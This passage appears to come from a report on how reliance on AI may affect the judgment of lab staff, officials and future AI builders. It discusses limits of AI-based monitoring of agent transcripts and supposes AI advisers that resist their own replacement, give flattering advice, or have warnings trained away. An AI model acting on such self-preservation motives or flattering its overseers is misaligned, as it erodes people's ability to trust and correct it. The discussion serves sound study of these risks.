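These are the opinions of volunteers who were not anonymous and whose employer sells the product. METR (2026) concluded that a later Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. People can also misjudge AI's effect on their own work. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools are far better now, but someone who misjudges their own speed could easily miss a gradual loss of skill.

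The volume of AI work makes supervision harder even for people who keep their skills. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

Anthropic therefore uses AI to monitor AI agents. IT之家 reports that its monitoring system flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week and selects the 50 or so most urgent for people to review, or about one in 2,000. This shows how little human attention is available, but not that anyone's judgment has got worse. If the software consistently misses some kind of problem, though, its supervisors will probably be slow to notice, because they rarely see the transcripts it doesn't pass on.

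Reviewers in ordinary companies seem to have kept up their standards by taking more time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. If reviewers had stopped thinking, they would have approved changes faster. An AI laboratory racing its rivals might be less willing to wait for careful reviews.

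### Whether experts are harder to persuade

Laboratory staff and the public expect different things of AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,334 Anthropic employees with 10,980 American adults. Among the employees, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. People who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. The two groups may therefore reason in similar ways from different starting beliefs, at least about jobs. The survey didn't test how easily a chatbot could change either group's views.

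A medical study tests more directly whether expertise protects people from bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the most experienced did much better than the inexperienced (46% correct versus 20%), but still far less accurately than when the suggestion was right.

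Staff at AI labs are experts on AI, but many have no special training in ethics or international strategy. On questions such as when to end a pause, some may be more like the inexperienced radiologists than the experienced ones.

Well-informed people are hard to persuade about the danger from AI. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 specialists and skilled forecasters who disagreed about it. After long discussion, the worried group still put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. AI might persuade such people better than they persuaded each other, since chatbots have changed more minds than champion debaters have. But in the conspiracy experiments, frequent users of AI changed their beliefs less than other people did, so AI may be less persuasive to the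 staff of AI laboratories, who are among its heaviest users.

That resistance would help preserve the builders' present views through a delay, including their mistakes. Estimates of 20% and 0.12% can't both be well founded, and people who aren't persuaded by bad arguments may also ignore good ones that would correct them.

### Officials who consult chatbots

Politicians have begun to use the same assistants. In 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. The same year, *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed a law about stolen water meters, and learned only later that ChatGPT had written it.

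These cases show that officials use chatbots for advice and drafting, but not that the chatbots changed anyone's judgment. Kyle's question about small businesses is the closest to a worrying case, because the answer could influence AI policy and came from a product whose maker benefits when more firms adopt AI. Parliaments could learn more by giving an AI assistant to some members' offices before others and comparing how the two groups draft amendments and question witnesses.

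### Pressure from customers, voters and colleagues

Customers' attachment to an AI has already changed a laboratory's decision. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they felt they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. This product decision had little to do with how fast to develop AI or what to use it for, but a company might face similar protests if it tried to withdraw a popular model for safety reasons.

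Voters could have a similar effect on AI policy only if AI changed many people's opinions about AI, or opinions that decide who governs it, and politicians responded. The survey experiments show that AI can change opinions under test conditions. In the British companion trial, a month with a warm chatbot made people more likely to think that AI is conscious, a belief that could build support for giving AI legal protection. But none of these experiments tracked whether a change in opinion led to a change in law. That would be difficult to trace, because accidents, job losses and news coverage also affect what voters think of AI.

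Builders also influence one another, and AI may be reducing their contact. In the Anthropic interviews, one employee said they now took 80% to 90% of their questions to Claude, and a senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues asked for help less often. About half of the interviewees reported no change in how their teams worked together. OpenAI reports that fewer researchers attend the sessions where colleagues help with failed experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them.

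Most of these questions are technical, and staff benefit from getting answers faster. But staff also learn what their colleagues think by talking casually with them. Without those conversations, an engineer with doubts about a project may never learn that the person at the next desk shares them. Neither company measured whether this has narrowed the range of views inside laboratories, so any claim that it has is an inference.

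### Builders who grew up with AI

Enough young people use AI for its effect on their values to matter eventually. In a Pew Research Center survey from late 2025, 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used chatbots, and about three in ten did so every day. Gallup found that many young people also use AI for company. The effect on their values as adults is unknown because few of them have been adults for long.

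Someone who was 12 when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 is now about 16 and will be 22 in 2032. Suppose that from then on a laboratory refills a fraction q of its posts each year, and that a fraction h of those go to people of that age or younger. After n years their share of the staff is

share = h × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

If the laboratory refills a tenth of its posts each year and gives half of those to this generation, the share reaches 20% by 2037. If only a fifth go to this generation, the share is 8%. The lower figure may be more accurate, because Wilmers and colleagues find that junior positions make up a shrinking part of Anthropic's technical hiring. The company's workforce has also been getting older, according to Hale (2026). A laboratory that grew quickly could hire young people faster than this.

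Junior staff seldom decide what an AI laboratory builds. Someone born in 2010 won't be 40, about the age of OpenAI's Sam Altman today, until 2050. Generational change therefore wouldn't matter in a delay of months. It would begin to affect junior staff after about ten years, and most leaders only after twenty or more.

A milder form of this has already begun. A student who started university in autumn 2022 could use chatbots for nearly their whole degree and could have joined an AI lab this year. These students grew up before chatbots, so AI probably did little to shape their basic values, but they may have had less practice reasoning without it.

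Growing up with AI could also leave people better prepared. Marchal and colleagues describe AI tutors that adapt to each learner and could give far more people access to specialised knowledge. They also propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience. Whether tutors help would depend largely on their design, as it did in the Turkish school experiment.

### AI advisers who urge caution

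Builders who rely on AI might become more careful. The essay *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* imagines AI systems that map the likely results of policies and advise leaders throughout society. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion (AI building better AI, faster and faster) were likely, advisers that reasoned well should notice and warn against it, and people could coordinate in response. Dai has similarly suggested that AI with enough strategic ability might recognise that it was not yet good enough at alignment or philosophy to improve itself safely, and might help people to arrange a pause.

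The essay also cites David Mannheim's point that an AI building its successor guarantees its own replacement. That would give it a motive to object and make its warnings harder to trust, since a leader might be unable to tell whether the AI was concerned for humanity or trying to preserve itself.

Companies have a motive of their own, which is to train away any concerns their systems express about AI development. Suppose a leader thinks a project has a 50% chance of being dangerous. An honest adviser warns about 90% of dangerous projects and 10% of safe ones, so if it gives no warning, the chance of danger falls to 10%. Now suppose the company's training has halved both rates, to 45% and 5%. When the adviser gives no warning, the chance of danger is

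0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.95) ≈ 37%.

A leader who didn't know about the training would go ahead, believing the risk was 10%. The numbers are invented, but the danger is realistic because missing warnings are much harder to notice than false ones.

Sycophancy could have the same result without any plan to hide the risk. The essay compares a good adviser to a doctor, who serves the patient's health even when the patient wants something else. A leader who badly wants to launch is like the people who asked a flattering chatbot about their quarrels and became more certain that they were right.

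A comment on the essay raises a deeper problem, similar to the one Dai put to Davidson. AI lags in philosophy and long-range strategy, where data and feedback are scarce, and judging whether to allow an intelligence explosion requires both. A leader who has watched an assistant find subtle bugs for years has good reason to trust it with code, and may trust its strategic advice just as much. AI advisers could then be most persuasive on the questions where they are least reliable. This is an inference, but it fits the experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which people who never saw the right answers failed to learn which AI to trust.

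Leaders could partly protect themselves by consulting models from rival companies and checking earlier forecasts against events. The essay proposes tests of whether an AI reasons like a trustworthy adviser. Leaders could also give more weight to warnings than to reassurance, since they can usually reverse a decision to wait. Bostrom would reply that waiting is irreversible for the people who die in the meantime.

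If each laboratory consults its own models, even excellent advice might reach only some builders, so that some hear warnings while others race ahead. The essay says this would turn a stag hunt, in which everyone does best by cooperating as long as the others do too, into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do. It proposes shared institutions, such as structured debates between advisers, that could bring the conflicting advice together before anyone acts on it.
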